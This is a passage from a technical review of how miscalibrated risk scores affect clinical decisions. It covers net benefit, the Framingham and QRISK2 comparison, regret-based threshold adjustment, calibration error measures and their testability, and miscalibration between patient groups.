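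Miscalibration did less damage for models that ranked patients well and for thresholds near the event rate. When the threshold equals the event rate, treating everybody and treating nobody both have a net benefit of zero. A useful model's advantage over the better of the two is largest there, so miscalibration can remove much of it before the model becomes harmful.

In a second set of simulations, adding a new marker to a calibrated model raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. When the extended model underpredicted, the original model had the higher net benefit at some thresholds below the event rate. At those thresholds, a hospital that chose by AUC would have replaced its model with a worse one.

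The best-known real case is the Framingham score for cardiovascular risk. NICE, the British health guidance body, recommended an adjusted version until February 2010, when it withdrew the recommendation and left doctors free to choose a calculator. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared the adjusted version with QRISK2 on the records of two million patients from 364 general practices. Framingham overpredicted men's risk by about five percentage points at every age from 35 to 74. Out of 1,000 men, it put 206 at a risk of 20% or more. QRISK2 put a similar number, 191, at 15% or more, and each group included 27 men who developed cardiovascular disease during the study.

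The overall ten-year risk was 8.7% for men and 6.6% for women, far below the customary threshold of 20%. Overprediction can do harm when the threshold is above the overall risk. At the 20% threshold, using QRISK2 instead of Framingham was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no increase in unnecessary treatment. For women, Framingham did no better than using no model. Collins and Altman concluded that Framingham had no clinical benefit at that threshold for either sex. Van Calster and Vickers describe the same result more strongly, calling the model harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

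Framingham also ranked patients less well than QRISK2, and part of QRISK2's advantage in net benefit may come from that. Collins and Altman's table gives AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for Framingham among men, and 0.802 and 0.776 among women. The two practically equal AUCs that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues take from this test are QRISK2's for men and Framingham's for women. The near doubling in the number of men selected is still mostly due to calibration, because Framingham's numbers at a 20% threshold are so close to QRISK2's at 15%.

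In 2012 the trade paper Pulse quoted John Ashcroft, a general practitioner in Derbyshire, who thought that NICE had set the 20% threshold too high and that Framingham's overprediction had partly cancelled the mistake. If the right threshold was 15%, a score five percentage points too high would have selected roughly the right men. But nobody had planned this, and a doctor who switched to the better calculator and kept the 20% threshold would have treated fewer men than before. Ashcroft intended to use QRISK2 and to discuss treatment with patients whose risk was as low as 10%.

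Calculators newer than Framingham have also overestimated risk. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, used data from UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers, to test the three calculators that British, European and American guidelines now recommend. All three overestimated risk, particularly for older people. Volunteers tend to be healthier than the general public, which may explain some of the overestimate.

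Van Calster and Vickers cite a study that shows both kinds of error among men referred for a prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underpredicted risk at thresholds below that rate and was harmful at some of them. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model overpredicted risk at thresholds above that rate and was harmful at some of those. Sunnybrook ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, according to *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*.

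A single model can also fail at both low and high thresholds. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to contain only benign tissue. A model that predicts benign tissue could spare some men the operation. Van Calster and Vickers fitted one on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana. Its scores were too extreme for the new patients, and it did worse than treating all of them as benign at thresholds up to 0.15 and worse than treating none as benign between 0.65 and 0.90. The upper range matters more in practice because leaving cancer behind is much worse than an unnecessary operation, so a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before skipping the operation.

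With only 315 patients, some of that result could be chance. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), the journal version of the note on decision curves, warns that in a particular sample a calibrated model can fall below treat-all or treat-none, and a miscalibrated one can stay above both. The identity for net benefit always holds for the patients in the data, but the outcome rates on each side of the threshold may be different for the next patients. Hoessly recommends plotting confidence bands around the curve.

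### Calibration is more than enough to avoid harm

If a score is calibrated, people who share a score of t or more have an outcome rate of at least t, and people who share a lower score have a rate below t. Neither of the two conditions for harm can then occur, except by chance. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) proved this in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, and they argue that people who build risk models should therefore aim for moderate calibration, E[Y|S] = S.

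But a model can be miscalibrated without being harmful at any threshold. In Hoessly's example, a model gives half of 100 patients a score of 0.8 and the other half a score of 0.2, while the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. At any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.8, the model selects the first half, whose true rate is above the threshold, and leaves out the second half, whose true rate is below it. At lower thresholds it selects everybody and at higher ones nobody, which is the better of those two policies in each range because the overall rate is 0.5.

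For thresholds above 0.2 and up to 0.8, these wrong scores lead to the same decisions as the true rates. Outside that range, the model can miss some of the available benefit. At a threshold of 0.85 it selects nobody, although half of the patients have a rate of 0.9. Correct scores would select those patients, which by the identity would give a net benefit of 0.5/0.15 × 0.05, or about 0.17. The model isn't harmful, because treating nobody is better than treating everybody, but it has no benefit at this threshold.

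Avoiding harm is a weak requirement in another way, since it applies only to the population as a whole. Hoessly also constructs a calibrated score that is harmful among men and among women separately.

### Should the threshold move?

Correcting a miscalibrated score requires outcome data. A clinic that adopts a model from another country may have none yet, and may suspect only that the scores are off by some amount in an unknown direction. Rothblum and Yona ask whether such a clinic should apply a different threshold.

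In the formula for net benefit, the threshold t sets the penalty for false positives and determines who gets treated. The penalty depends on the gain G and the loss L, which stay the same even if the model is inaccurate, so Rothblum and Yona keep t for setting the penalty. They let the clinic select patients with a different number, which we can call the *cutoff*.

An extreme case shows why a different cutoff might help. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 100% when the true rate is 95%, and the threshold is 99%. At that threshold, each unnecessary treatment cancels out 99 useful ones. The model selects everybody, and its net benefit is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, compared with zero for treating nobody. At a threshold of 50%, the same five-point error would not change who is treated.

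Suppose the clinic knows only that the *maximum calibration error* is at most α, which means that the outcome rate at every score is within α of that score. For each cutoff, Rothblum and Yona find the largest possible *regret* across all populations and models that satisfy this bound. Regret is the utility lost compared with the cutoff that would have been best in hindsight. They recommend the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule known as *minimax regret*. This cutoff depends only on t and α.

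| Threshold t | Recommended cutoff |
|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0 (treat everybody) |
| From α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| From α to 1 − α | t |
| From 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 (treat nobody) |

When t = 0.05, the gain from treating a case is 19 times the harm of treating a non-case. If α is 0.04, the cutoff stays at 0.05. If α is 0.08, the cutoff falls to 2 × 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.02. If α is 0.10 or more, the clinic should treat everybody.

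The proof shows that the worst case is always a model that gives everyone the same score, so only two cases need comparing. With α = 0.04 and a cutoff of 0.05, everyone might score just below the cutoff but have a true risk of 0.09, so the clinic would wrongly leave out people whose risk is 0.04 above the threshold. Or everyone might score just above the cutoff but have a true risk of 0.01, so the clinic would wrongly treat people whose risk is 0.04 below the threshold. The two possible losses are equal, so moving the cutoff either way would make one of them larger.

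With α = 0.08, the largest possible losses on the two sides of the cutoff are no longer equal. People just below the cutoff could have a risk of 0.13, which is 0.08 above the threshold. People just above it can't have a risk below zero, which is only 0.05 below the threshold. Lowering the cutoff to 0.02 makes the largest loss 0.05 on both sides, since people just below it could then have a risk of at most 0.10. But this is a weak reason to choose 0.02, because treating everybody, or using any cutoff between 0 and 0.02, also has a largest possible loss of 0.05. The formula gives the highest of these cutoffs, which are all equally good by this standard.

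Most thresholds should stay the same even when the scores may be miscalibrated. If the scores could be off by at most α, the cutoff should move only when the threshold t is within α of 0 or 1. Thresholds are that extreme when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. A clinic with a threshold of 0.20, for example, should keep it unless it thinks the scores could be off by more than 20 percentage points.

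Rothblum and Yona tried the method on data from two trials with 2,159 brain injury patients, 23% of whom died within six months. They used a random 80% of the patients to fit a model that predicted death. On the remaining patients, the model was well calibrated, had an AUC of about 0.8, and beat both simple policies at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. Over 100 random splits of the data, the formula for maximum error often lowered the net benefit. Few patients had high scores, so the error at those scores was large, and the resulting α changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the model worked well.

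The other tests therefore used a second formula, based on the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between score and outcome rate. This formula doesn't change the same middle range of thresholds, but it moves the cutoff more sharply near 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the clinic treats almost everybody at thresholds below one sixth and nobody at thresholds above five sixths.

In one test, researchers trained a model on all patients without data on who had suffered hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, before or on admission to hospital. The model was much less well calibrated for the hypoxic patients, and at some thresholds it was harmful for them. Using the second formula with α = 0.2 practically eliminated the harm. Part of this success is automatic, because at the lowest and highest thresholds the formula replaces the model with one of the two simple policies, and so can't do worse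 than that policy. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the formula changes nothing, so it can't remove any harm there.

Another test varied the amount of training data from 20% to 80% of the patients and tried values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for α. The researchers averaged the net benefit over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With little training data, the original threshold did harm, and the adjusted cutoffs reduced that harm. With more data the model improved, and assuming too large an error reduced the net benefit. For example, with α = 0.2 the clinic treats almost everyone at a threshold of 0.15, although the well-trained model was useful at that threshold. The average also gives thresholds near 0 and 1, the only ones at which the method has any effect, as much weight as those that doctors would use for these patients.

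The clinic thus needs a good estimate of α, which is hard to get without outcomes. If it has enough outcomes to estimate α, it can usually tell from the same data whether the scores are too high or too low, so it no longer has to guard against both. For example, if its own records showed that a score was five points too high, as Framingham was for British men, it could subtract five points and keep its threshold.

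## How much calibration does a decision-maker need, and can it be tested?

A clinic deciding how far to trust its scores needs a measure of miscalibration that is small only when acting on the scores does little harm, and that it can estimate from its own patients' outcomes. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), meets the first requirement, but the clinic can't estimate it from those outcomes when scores are continuous. No measure can fully meet both requirements for people who act on exact scores.

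### Trusting a score without regret

Suppose a decision-maker acts on every score as if it were the true probability. Her *swap regret* is the most she could have gained by replacing some of her actions with others, making the same replacement every time she took a given action. Scores are calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever actions are available and however people value the results. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this equivalence to Foster and Vohra, who published it in the late 1990s.

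The first half of the proof repeats the argument for thresholds. If 30% of the candidates with a score of 0.30 have the outcome, the best action for a probability of 0.30 is also the best action for those candidates. For the second half, suppose that candidates with a score of s have a true rate of r, and that a decision-maker who announces a number a receives a payoff of 1 − (a − Y)². A decision-maker who trusts the score announces s, but would gain (s − r)² on average by announcing r instead.

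A clinic that either treats or doesn't treat could replace its decisions by withholding the drug from everyone it treated or giving it to everyone it left out. It has no swap regret if the outcome rate is at least t among the treated and at most t among the rest, the same conditions under which a model does no harm. The clinic with doubled scores and a threshold of 0.20 meets both conditions, since the rate is 0.24 among the 600 patients it treats and 0.04 among the other 400. It would still gain 30 units by withholding the drug from the 300 patients with a score of 0.36, but swap regret excludes this gain because a replacement must apply to everyone who received the same action.

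A yes-or-no decision therefore doesn't require full calibration. But Hoessly's miscalibrated model, which did no harm at any threshold when there were two actions, causes regret when there are three. Suppose a doctor does nothing below 0.5, prescribes a drug from 0.5 to 0.85 and operates from 0.85 upwards. She gives the drug to patients with a score of 0.8, but their true rate is 0.9, so she would do better by replacing every prescription with an operation.

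Hu and Wu's own measure is the *calibration decision loss*, or CDL. For a given decision problem, they calculate how much a person who trusts the scores would gain if someone replaced each score with the actual outcome rate at that score. The CDL is the largest such gain over all problems with utilities between 0 and 1. It does count gains like the clinic's 30 units, and it is related to the ECE by

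ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2·ECE.

The range is wide because the ECE does not depend on where the thresholds are. In Hu and Wu's example, half of the candidates have a score of 0.4 and a true rate of 0.2, and the others have a score of 0.6 and a true rate of 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing. Someone with a threshold of 0.7 would treat nobody and miss the half whose rate is 0.8.

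Gopalan and Hu give examples at both ends of the range, each with an ECE of 0.05. In the first, everyone has a score of 0.50 and a true rate of 0.55. Going by the score, a person who earns 1 for a correct yes-or-no guess has no reason to prefer "yes". If she guesses "no", she is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. In the second, the scores are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. At any threshold, only about one candidate in twenty is on the wrong side, and the largest possible loss is about 0.0025, one-fortieth of the loss in the first example.

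### Nearly calibrated scores, bad decisions

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure *actionable* if a small value limits the loss from trusting the scores, and *testable* if one can estimate it reliably from data. The *distance from calibration*, which is the smallest average change that would make the scores calibrated, is testable, but they show with a short example that it isn't actionable.

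Put in terms of 1,000 patients, 750 will have the outcome and 250 won't. A score of 0.75 for everyone is calibrated. Now lower the score to 0.749 for the 750 cases and raise it to 0.751 for the 250 non-cases. The scores are within 0.001 of calibrated ones, but a clinic with a threshold of 0.75 treats all of the non-cases and none of the cases. With a penalty of 0.75 for each unnecessary treatment and 0.25 for each missed case, the average loss is

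(250 × 0.75 + 750 × 0.25)/1,000 = 3/8.

Someone who knew what the two scores meant would do the opposite and lose nothing. With the original score of 0.75, the clinic would have treated everyone and lost 3/16, so changing the score by one thousandth doubled the loss.

The ECE jumps from zero to just over 3/8 when the scores change slightly. Błasiok and colleagues, who proposed the distance from calibration in 2023, had used a similar example to argue against the ECE, because they thought no sensible measure should jump after so small a change. Rossellini and colleagues conclude that a sensible measure can jump, because decisions made at a threshold also jump.

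The example is extreme, since every patient is within a thousandth of the threshold and the scores rank every non-case above every case. It proves that a small distance from calibration guarantees nothing about decisions, but not that such losses are common. A simulation by Rossellini and colleagues gives some idea of less contrived cases. They fitted simple models to 100 artificial datasets, many with a pattern the models couldn't represent, and made decisions at a threshold of 0.35. Models with a low ECE lost little, but the distance from calibration was only loosely related to the loss, and sometimes almost unrelated.

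### Calibrated scores, bad measurements

Calculating the ECE requires the outcome rate at each score. The clinic's table has four scores with at least 100 patients each, so counting outcomes is enough to estimate these rates. But many models produce continuous scores that no two patients share, so each score has only one outcome.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example of perfectly calibrated scores that look miscalibrated in every sample. The scores are drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and each outcome happens with exactly the probability that its score states. In a sample, the outcome rate at each score is either 0 or 1, because no two candidates share a score, so it differs from the score by at least 1/3. The ECE calculated from the sample averages about 0.48, whatever the sample size. The CDL is also at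 least 1/9 in every sample.

The usual remedy is to group the scores into bins, but the result can depend on the bins. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common types of candidate. One type scores just below 0.5 and never has the outcome, and the other scores just above 0.5 and always does. An even number of equal bins separates the two types and gives a calibration error near 1/2. An odd number puts them in the same bin and gives an error near zero.

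A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a low ECE for every population only if the models it produces usually have a limited number of distinct scores. That excludes logistic regression, one of the most common models in medicine. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that a measure can't both limit the swap regret of everyone who acts on the exact score and approach zero in large samples of calibrated scores.

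### Checking ranges of scores

Rossellini and colleagues propose checking ranges of scores instead of single values. Their *cutoff calibration error* is

the largest value of |E[(Y − S)·1{S in I}]| over all intervals I,

where 1{S in I} is 1 for candidates whose score is in the interval and 0 for the rest. To compute it, take a range, add up the scores of the candidates in it, subtract the number who had the outcome and divide by the total number of candidates. Then find the range with the largest gap. The clinic's doubled scores add up to 320 over all patients, 160 of whom have a heart attack, so the error is 0.16. A range can contain thousands of candidates even if no two have the same score, which makes the error possible to estimate.

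The cutoff error also limits the harm at a threshold. If utilities are scaled so that G + L = 1, the clinic's gain from withholding treatment from everyone it treated would be E[(t − Y)·1{S ≥ t}]. Everyone in that group has a score of at least t, so the gain is no more than E[(S − Y)·1{S ≥ t}], which can't exceed the cutoff error. The same reasoning applies to the untreated group, so with two actions, swap regret is at most twice the cutoff error. With more actions, the limit grows in proportion to their number, according to a result by Roth and Shi that Bairaktari and colleagues cite.

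This approach does not protect against errors that cancel. Suppose that scores along the whole scale alternate between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, at closely spaced values. The ECE is 0.1, but the errors nearly cancel within any range, so the cutoff error is close to zero. Someone who knew the pattern could make better decisions. Rossellini and colleagues accept this. They guarantee only that trusting the score loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with any *monotone* correction, which is one that never reverses the order of two candidates. They argue that no one would adopt a rule like carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

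Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone corrections address only scores that are too high or too low overall, not overconfident ones. This seems too strong, because a monotone correction can pull overconfident scores back towards the average without changing their order. But it can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. In the example with a loss of 3/8, the best monotone correction again gives everyone the same score, which removes only half the loss.

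The guarantee also takes a lot of data. With 95% confidence, the proven margin of error for the cutoff error is about 22.4/√n, where n is the number of candidates. For 10,000 patients the margin is 0.22, which is too wide to be useful, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 200,000 patients. The two million patients in the British test of Framingham would give 0.016. These worst-case margins hold for every model and population, and the actual error in the estimate is probably much smaller. A clinic that knows its threshold can count outcomes on each side of it instead of measuring cutoff error. Cutoff error is more useful to a developer who doesn't know which thresholds people will apply.

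### Choosing which corrections to consider

Monotone corrections are one of many possible families. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines the CDL relative to a family the user chooses, as the most that any decision-maker could gain from a correction in that family. The paper then shows for which families one can estimate the CDL from data.

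The answer depends on how finely the family can sort candidates. Each correction in the family gives a rule of the form "treat if the corrected score is at least one half". The *VC dimension* is the largest number of scores for which these rules can pick out every possible subset. For monotone corrections it is 1, because no monotone correction selects the lower of two scores without the higher. If a correction may select up to r separate ranges of scores, the dimension is 2r. The strange umbrella rule needs only one range, so a family slightly larger than the monotone one would include it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a sample size roughly proportional to the dimension is enough, and that it must be at least on the order of the dimension's square root.

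Even smooth corrections, meaning all those that never move two scores further apart than they already were, are impossible to test with any finite sample. Such a correction can wiggle very slightly above and below one half, and the threshold turns each wiggle into a different decision. The family can therefore pick out any subset of any number of scores, so its dimension is infinite.

The user has to choose the family of corrections before seeing how the model fails, and has no protection against corrections outside that family. A hospital might reasonably accept monotone corrections if it trusts the model's ranking. If it suspects that the model ranks some patients wrongly, monotone corrections are a poor way to reveal the problem, because they cannot reverse the order of any two patients.

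### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues still allow every replacement of actions, but they have the decision-maker round the score to a grid and act on the rounded number. Many candidates then share each value, so the sample shows what happens at that value. Their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, is roughly the CDL of the rounded scores. They set the grid spacing to about the size of the loss they measure.

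Suppose the measure comes out at 0.05. The grid then has steps of 1/32, and each score moves at random to the step above or below, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged. A patient with a score of exactly 0.20 has a 60% chance of moving down to 0.1875 and a 40% chance of moving up to 0.21875. If the threshold is 0.20, this random move decides whether the patient gets the drug. The clinic could always round down instead, with similar guarantees, but then nobody with a score from 0.20 to just under 0.21875 would get the drug.

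In return, the guarantee covers any number of actions and any replacement. But it is loose. With a measured value of 0.05, swap regret could still be as high as 0.16 when the best and worst results are 1 apart.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the error in estimating their measure shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, the best possible rate. For an ordinary binned ECE with the same kind of rounding, the rate is only 1/n^(1/3). The faster rate includes a power of the logarithm of n, however, and ignoring constants, this factor still cancels the advantage at a million candidates. In their experiments, the new measure still varied less from sample to sample than the alternatives in most settings. It also tracked swap regret when the best correction wasn't monotone, which the cutoff error did not.

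### Calibration for a particular decision

The measures so far must work for unknown decision-makers. If the decisions are known, a much weaker form of calibration can be enough. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for outcomes with many categories, such as the possible diseases behind a skin lesion. Full calibration would require checking outcomes for every combination of predicted probabilities, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of diseases.

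Their alternative is *decision calibration*, which is defined for a set of decision-makers, each with their own losses. Predictions are decision calibrated if every member can correctly calculate, from the predictions alone, the average loss from following their own best rule or any other member's. Nobody in the set would then do better on average with another member's rule, because each person's own rule has the lowest predicted loss by construction and the predicted losses match the actual ones. Zhao and colleagues adjust a model so that its predictions are decision calibrated for everyone who chooses among a limited number of actions. On photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, their method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

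For a clinic with one threshold, a slightly stronger version by Noarov and colleagues (2023) requires the average score to equal the outcome rate both among patients at or above the threshold and among patients below it. Suppose the clinic's four groups, with true rates of 0.04, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.46, get scores of 0.07, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.42. Every score is wrong, but together they correctly predict 90 heart attacks among the 300 patients above the threshold of 0.20 and 70 among the 700 below it. If the clinic lowered its threshold to 0.10, however, it would expect 132 cases among the patients it treated, and the actual number would be 144.

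*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that if the conditions hold only approximately, swap regret is at most proportional to the error times the number of actions.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, consider someone who knows nothing about the errors except that the two conditions hold. They limit only the pattern of the errors, whereas Rothblum and Yona limit the size. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result is to trust the scores.

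The clinic example shows why. If the clinic trusts the scores, it treats 300 patients, and the conditions fix the number of cases among them at 90. It therefore earns 150 units, whatever the true rate at each score. Any other rule based on the scores would earn at most 150 if the scores were exactly right, and the clinic can't rule that out, so no other rule can guarantee more.

A rule with the best guarantee isn't always the best in practice. Suppose 10% of the patients with a score of 0.24 and 70% of those with a score of 0.42 would have a heart attack. Both conditions still hold, but the clinic would gain 250 units by treating only the 100 patients with the higher score. To find this out, it needs to look at the outcomes for each score separately.

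The less a clinic knows about how well scores are calibrated, the less the safest rule relies on them. If the clinic knows only that scores are right on average within each of several bins, it should act as if everyone in a bin had the bin's average score, which is close to rounding the scores. If it knows only that the average score matches the overall event rate, it should ignore the scores and treat everybody or nobody. A very cautious clinic therefore has no reason to use a model reported only to have good mean calibration, the weakest of Van Calster's four levels.

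Most clinics would find that too cautious, and caution can lower average utility. Kiyani and colleagues trained neural networks to predict bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, then compared trusting the predictions with a cautious rule suited to the partial calibration that such training produces. On ordinary bicycle test data, trusting the predictions gave an average utility of 0.474 and the cautious rule 0.463. When they altered the outcomes to hurt the trusting rule as much as possible while preserving the partial calibration, trusting the predictions gave 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412. The results are also limited to decision-makers who care only about average utility, so they don't cover the risk-averse surgical patient.

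Predicting losses correctly is easier than making good decisions. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues study forecasts of numerical outcomes, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient whenever a current one seems likely to leave within a certain number of days. Sahoo and colleagues find the exact condition under which forecasts correctly predict the average loss from every such threshold rule. But a forecaster can meet this condition by giving every patient the same overall distribution of stays. The hospital would then know its average loss in advance, but its decisions would be poor because the forecasts don't distinguish between patients.

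### Choosing a measure by its thresholds

A clinic choosing between models cares about more than calibration. If it picked the model with the lowest ECE, it could end up with the constant score of 0.16, which has an ECE of zero. The AUC, on the other hand, ignores miscalibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it describes how a model would perform after perfect calibration. Reporting both numbers doesn't settle the choice, because they have no common unit for trading one against the other.

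Squared error and logarithmic loss do have such a unit, because both are averages of the losses from decisions at different thresholds. In 1989 Schervish, building on work from the 1960s, showed that the same is true of every proper score, a result called the *Schervish representation*. For squared error the calculation is short. The penalties are again t for treating a non-case and 1 − t for missing a case. At a score of s, the system treats a non-case at every threshold up to s and misses a case at every threshold above it. Added up over all thresholds, the penalties are

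non-case: ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2

case: ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2.

Both are half the squared error. Other proper scores differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. Logarithmic loss uses a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which thresholds matter. Someone who is sure of the threshold should use net benefit, and someone who knows only a plausible range should average over that range. Flores and colleagues simplify the averaging by raising every score below the range to its lower end and lowering every score above the range to its upper end. The average is then the squared error of the adjusted scores, apart from a fixed correction and a change of scale. The adjustment doesn't change decisions at any threshold inside the range.

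Suppose the heart attack clinic thinks the right threshold is between 0.15 and 0.25. Doubling the scores raises its average penalty over that range from 0.096 to 0.104, or about 9%. The Brier score rises by about 35%, because it also counts the harm at thresholds the clinic would never use, such as 0.40 and 0.90. Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score for this in 2017, and averaging over only the plausible thresholds answers their objection. But a developer who optimises for the restricted measure has no incentive to get scores outside the range right, so a clinic whose threshold lies outside it shouldn't rely on those scores.

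Flores, Smith and colleagues similarly conclude in their clinical paper that a model may need to be calibrated only in a band around the thresholds that people might apply. The band should be wider if the disease could be more or less common where doctors use the model than where researchers tested it.

Few researchers choose measures this way. In Flores and colleagues' survey of conference papers, fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported a proper score. Even at the health conference, the AUC was the most popular measure.

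### When the decision-maker knows more than the score

These guarantees compare trusting the score with other rules that use only the score, but a doctor usually knows more. Suppose the clinic's computer gives the blood pressure score, and the doctor can also see who smokes. With a threshold of 0.20, she should treat a smoker who scores 0.10 and not treat a non-smoker who scores 0.25, because their true rates are 0.22 and 0.18. The score's calibration doesn't help her decide how far to depart from it.

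Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that, even among patients who look alike to the doctor, a higher calibrated score doesn't always mean a higher risk. If the model and the doctor are DeGroot's two calibrated experts, the event happens exactly when their estimates agree. Among patients whose risk the doctor puts at 1/4, the event is then certain for those the model scores 1/4 and won't happen for those it scores 3/4. If she treats only the patients with the higher score, she will make the wrong decision for every patient in this group.

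Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez call the missing property *human-alignment*. Roughly, the outcome rate should not fall when either the score or the person's own confidence rises. They prove that calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration, is enough to ensure this. If that calibration held exactly, the outcome rate would equal the score however confident the doctor was, and she could follow the score because it would already include what she knew.

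They tested the idea on data from four tasks in which people made yes-or-no judgements with a classifier's help. People decided better in the tasks where the classifier's confidence was better aligned with their own. The tasks could also have differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause. The same researchers returned to the question in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) examines how people learn to use such help. To build an aligned score for the clinic, a developer would have to record how likely the doctor thought a heart attack was before she saw the score, and few medical records include that estimate.

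## How does miscalibration between groups change who is treated?

The clinic's blood pressure score is calibrated for its 1,000 patients as a whole, but it is far too low for smokers. Of the 300 smokers, 200 have a score of 0.10 and 100 have a score of 0.25, so the clinic would expect 45 heart attacks among them, but they have 90. Among the 700 non-smokers it would expect 115, and they have 70. The *observed-to-expected ratio*, which is the observed number divided by the expected number, is 2.0 for smokers, 0.61 for non-smokers and 1 for all patients together.

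A score has *group calibration* if it is calibrated within each named group separately. Let h_g(s) be the outcome rate among members of group g who have a score of s. Group calibration requires h_g(s) = s for every group and every score. If each person belongs to one group, overall calibration requires only that the groups' rates average out to the score:

Σ_g w_g(s)·h_g(s) = s,

where w_g(s) is the share of people with that score who belong to group g. Group calibration therefore implies overall calibration, but the reverse is false because one group's error can cancel another's. The smaller a group is, the larger the error that a check on everyone can miss. If one person in ten with a given score belongs to the group, an error of nine percentage points in its rate cancels an error of one point the other way among everyone else.

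The blood pressure score is already the exact E[Y|X] for a clinic that records only blood pressure, so data from more patients would not fix its miscalibration between groups. The best predictor for a set of features is guaranteed to be calibrated within each group only if people with the same features have the same outcome rate in every group.

### One cutoff, several effective thresholds

Suppose that within each group the outcome rate rises with the score. Then, for a member of group g,

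S ≥ t exactly when h_g(S) ≥ h_g(t).

A cutoff of t on the score is therefore a cutoff of h_g(t) on the true risk for group g, meaning here the outcome rate among group members with the same score. h_g(t) is the group's *effective threshold*. If the scores are calibrated within each group, it equals t for every group.

In a hypothetical example, a health service treats people with a score of at least 7.5%. The true risk is 0.8 times the score in group A and 1.25 times the score in group B.

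| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective threshold | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Gain-to-loss ratio that would justify it | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| Score of a person whose true risk is 8% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Decision for that person | Treat | Don't treat |

Of two people with the same 8% risk, the one in group A is treated and the one in group B is not. By setting the threshold at 7.5%, the service has judged that the gain from treating a case is 12.3 times the loss from treating a non-case. But it acts as if the ratio were higher in group A and lower in group B, although nobody thinks the drug works better in group A. If five-ninths of the people at every score belong to group A, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, so a check on the whole population would miss the miscalibration within each group.

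People in group A with a true risk between 6% and 7.5% are treated unnecessarily, while people in group B with a true risk between 7.5% and 9.4% miss treatment they should receive. Each wrong decision does little harm because these people are all within two percentage points of the threshold. But the errors don't even out within a group, because they all go in the same direction.

Moving the cutoff can't solve this problem. A cutoff of 6% would give group B the intended threshold of 7.5% but lower group A's to 4.8%. If the true risk were 0.8 times the score in both groups, a cutoff of 9.4% would give both the intended threshold. An error that all groups share is therefore much easier to correct than one that differs between them.

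### Calibrated overall, harmful to men and to women

In Hoessly's example, a calibrated score does harm within both sexes. The example has 50 men and 50 women, two possible scores and a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows what would happen if each person's score were replaced by the true rate for people of the same sex with the same score.

| | Score | People | True rate | Cases | Treated using the score | Treated using group-calibrated scores |
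|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | No | No |
| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | No | Yes |

The score is calibrated, because 40 of the 50 people who score 0.8 have the outcome, as do 10 of the 50 who score 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 selects the people who score 0.8, giving 40 true positives and 10 false positives. At that threshold, each false positive cancels one true positive, so the net benefit is (40 − 10)/100 = 0.30. Treating everybody and treating nobody both have a net benefit of zero, so the model looks very useful.

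Among men, however, the model selects four cases and six non-cases. Its net benefit is (4 − 6)/50 = −0.04, so treating no men would be better. Among women, it selects 36 cases and four non-cases, for a net benefit of 0.64. Treating every woman would be better, because it would add six cases and four non-cases and raise the net benefit to 0.68.

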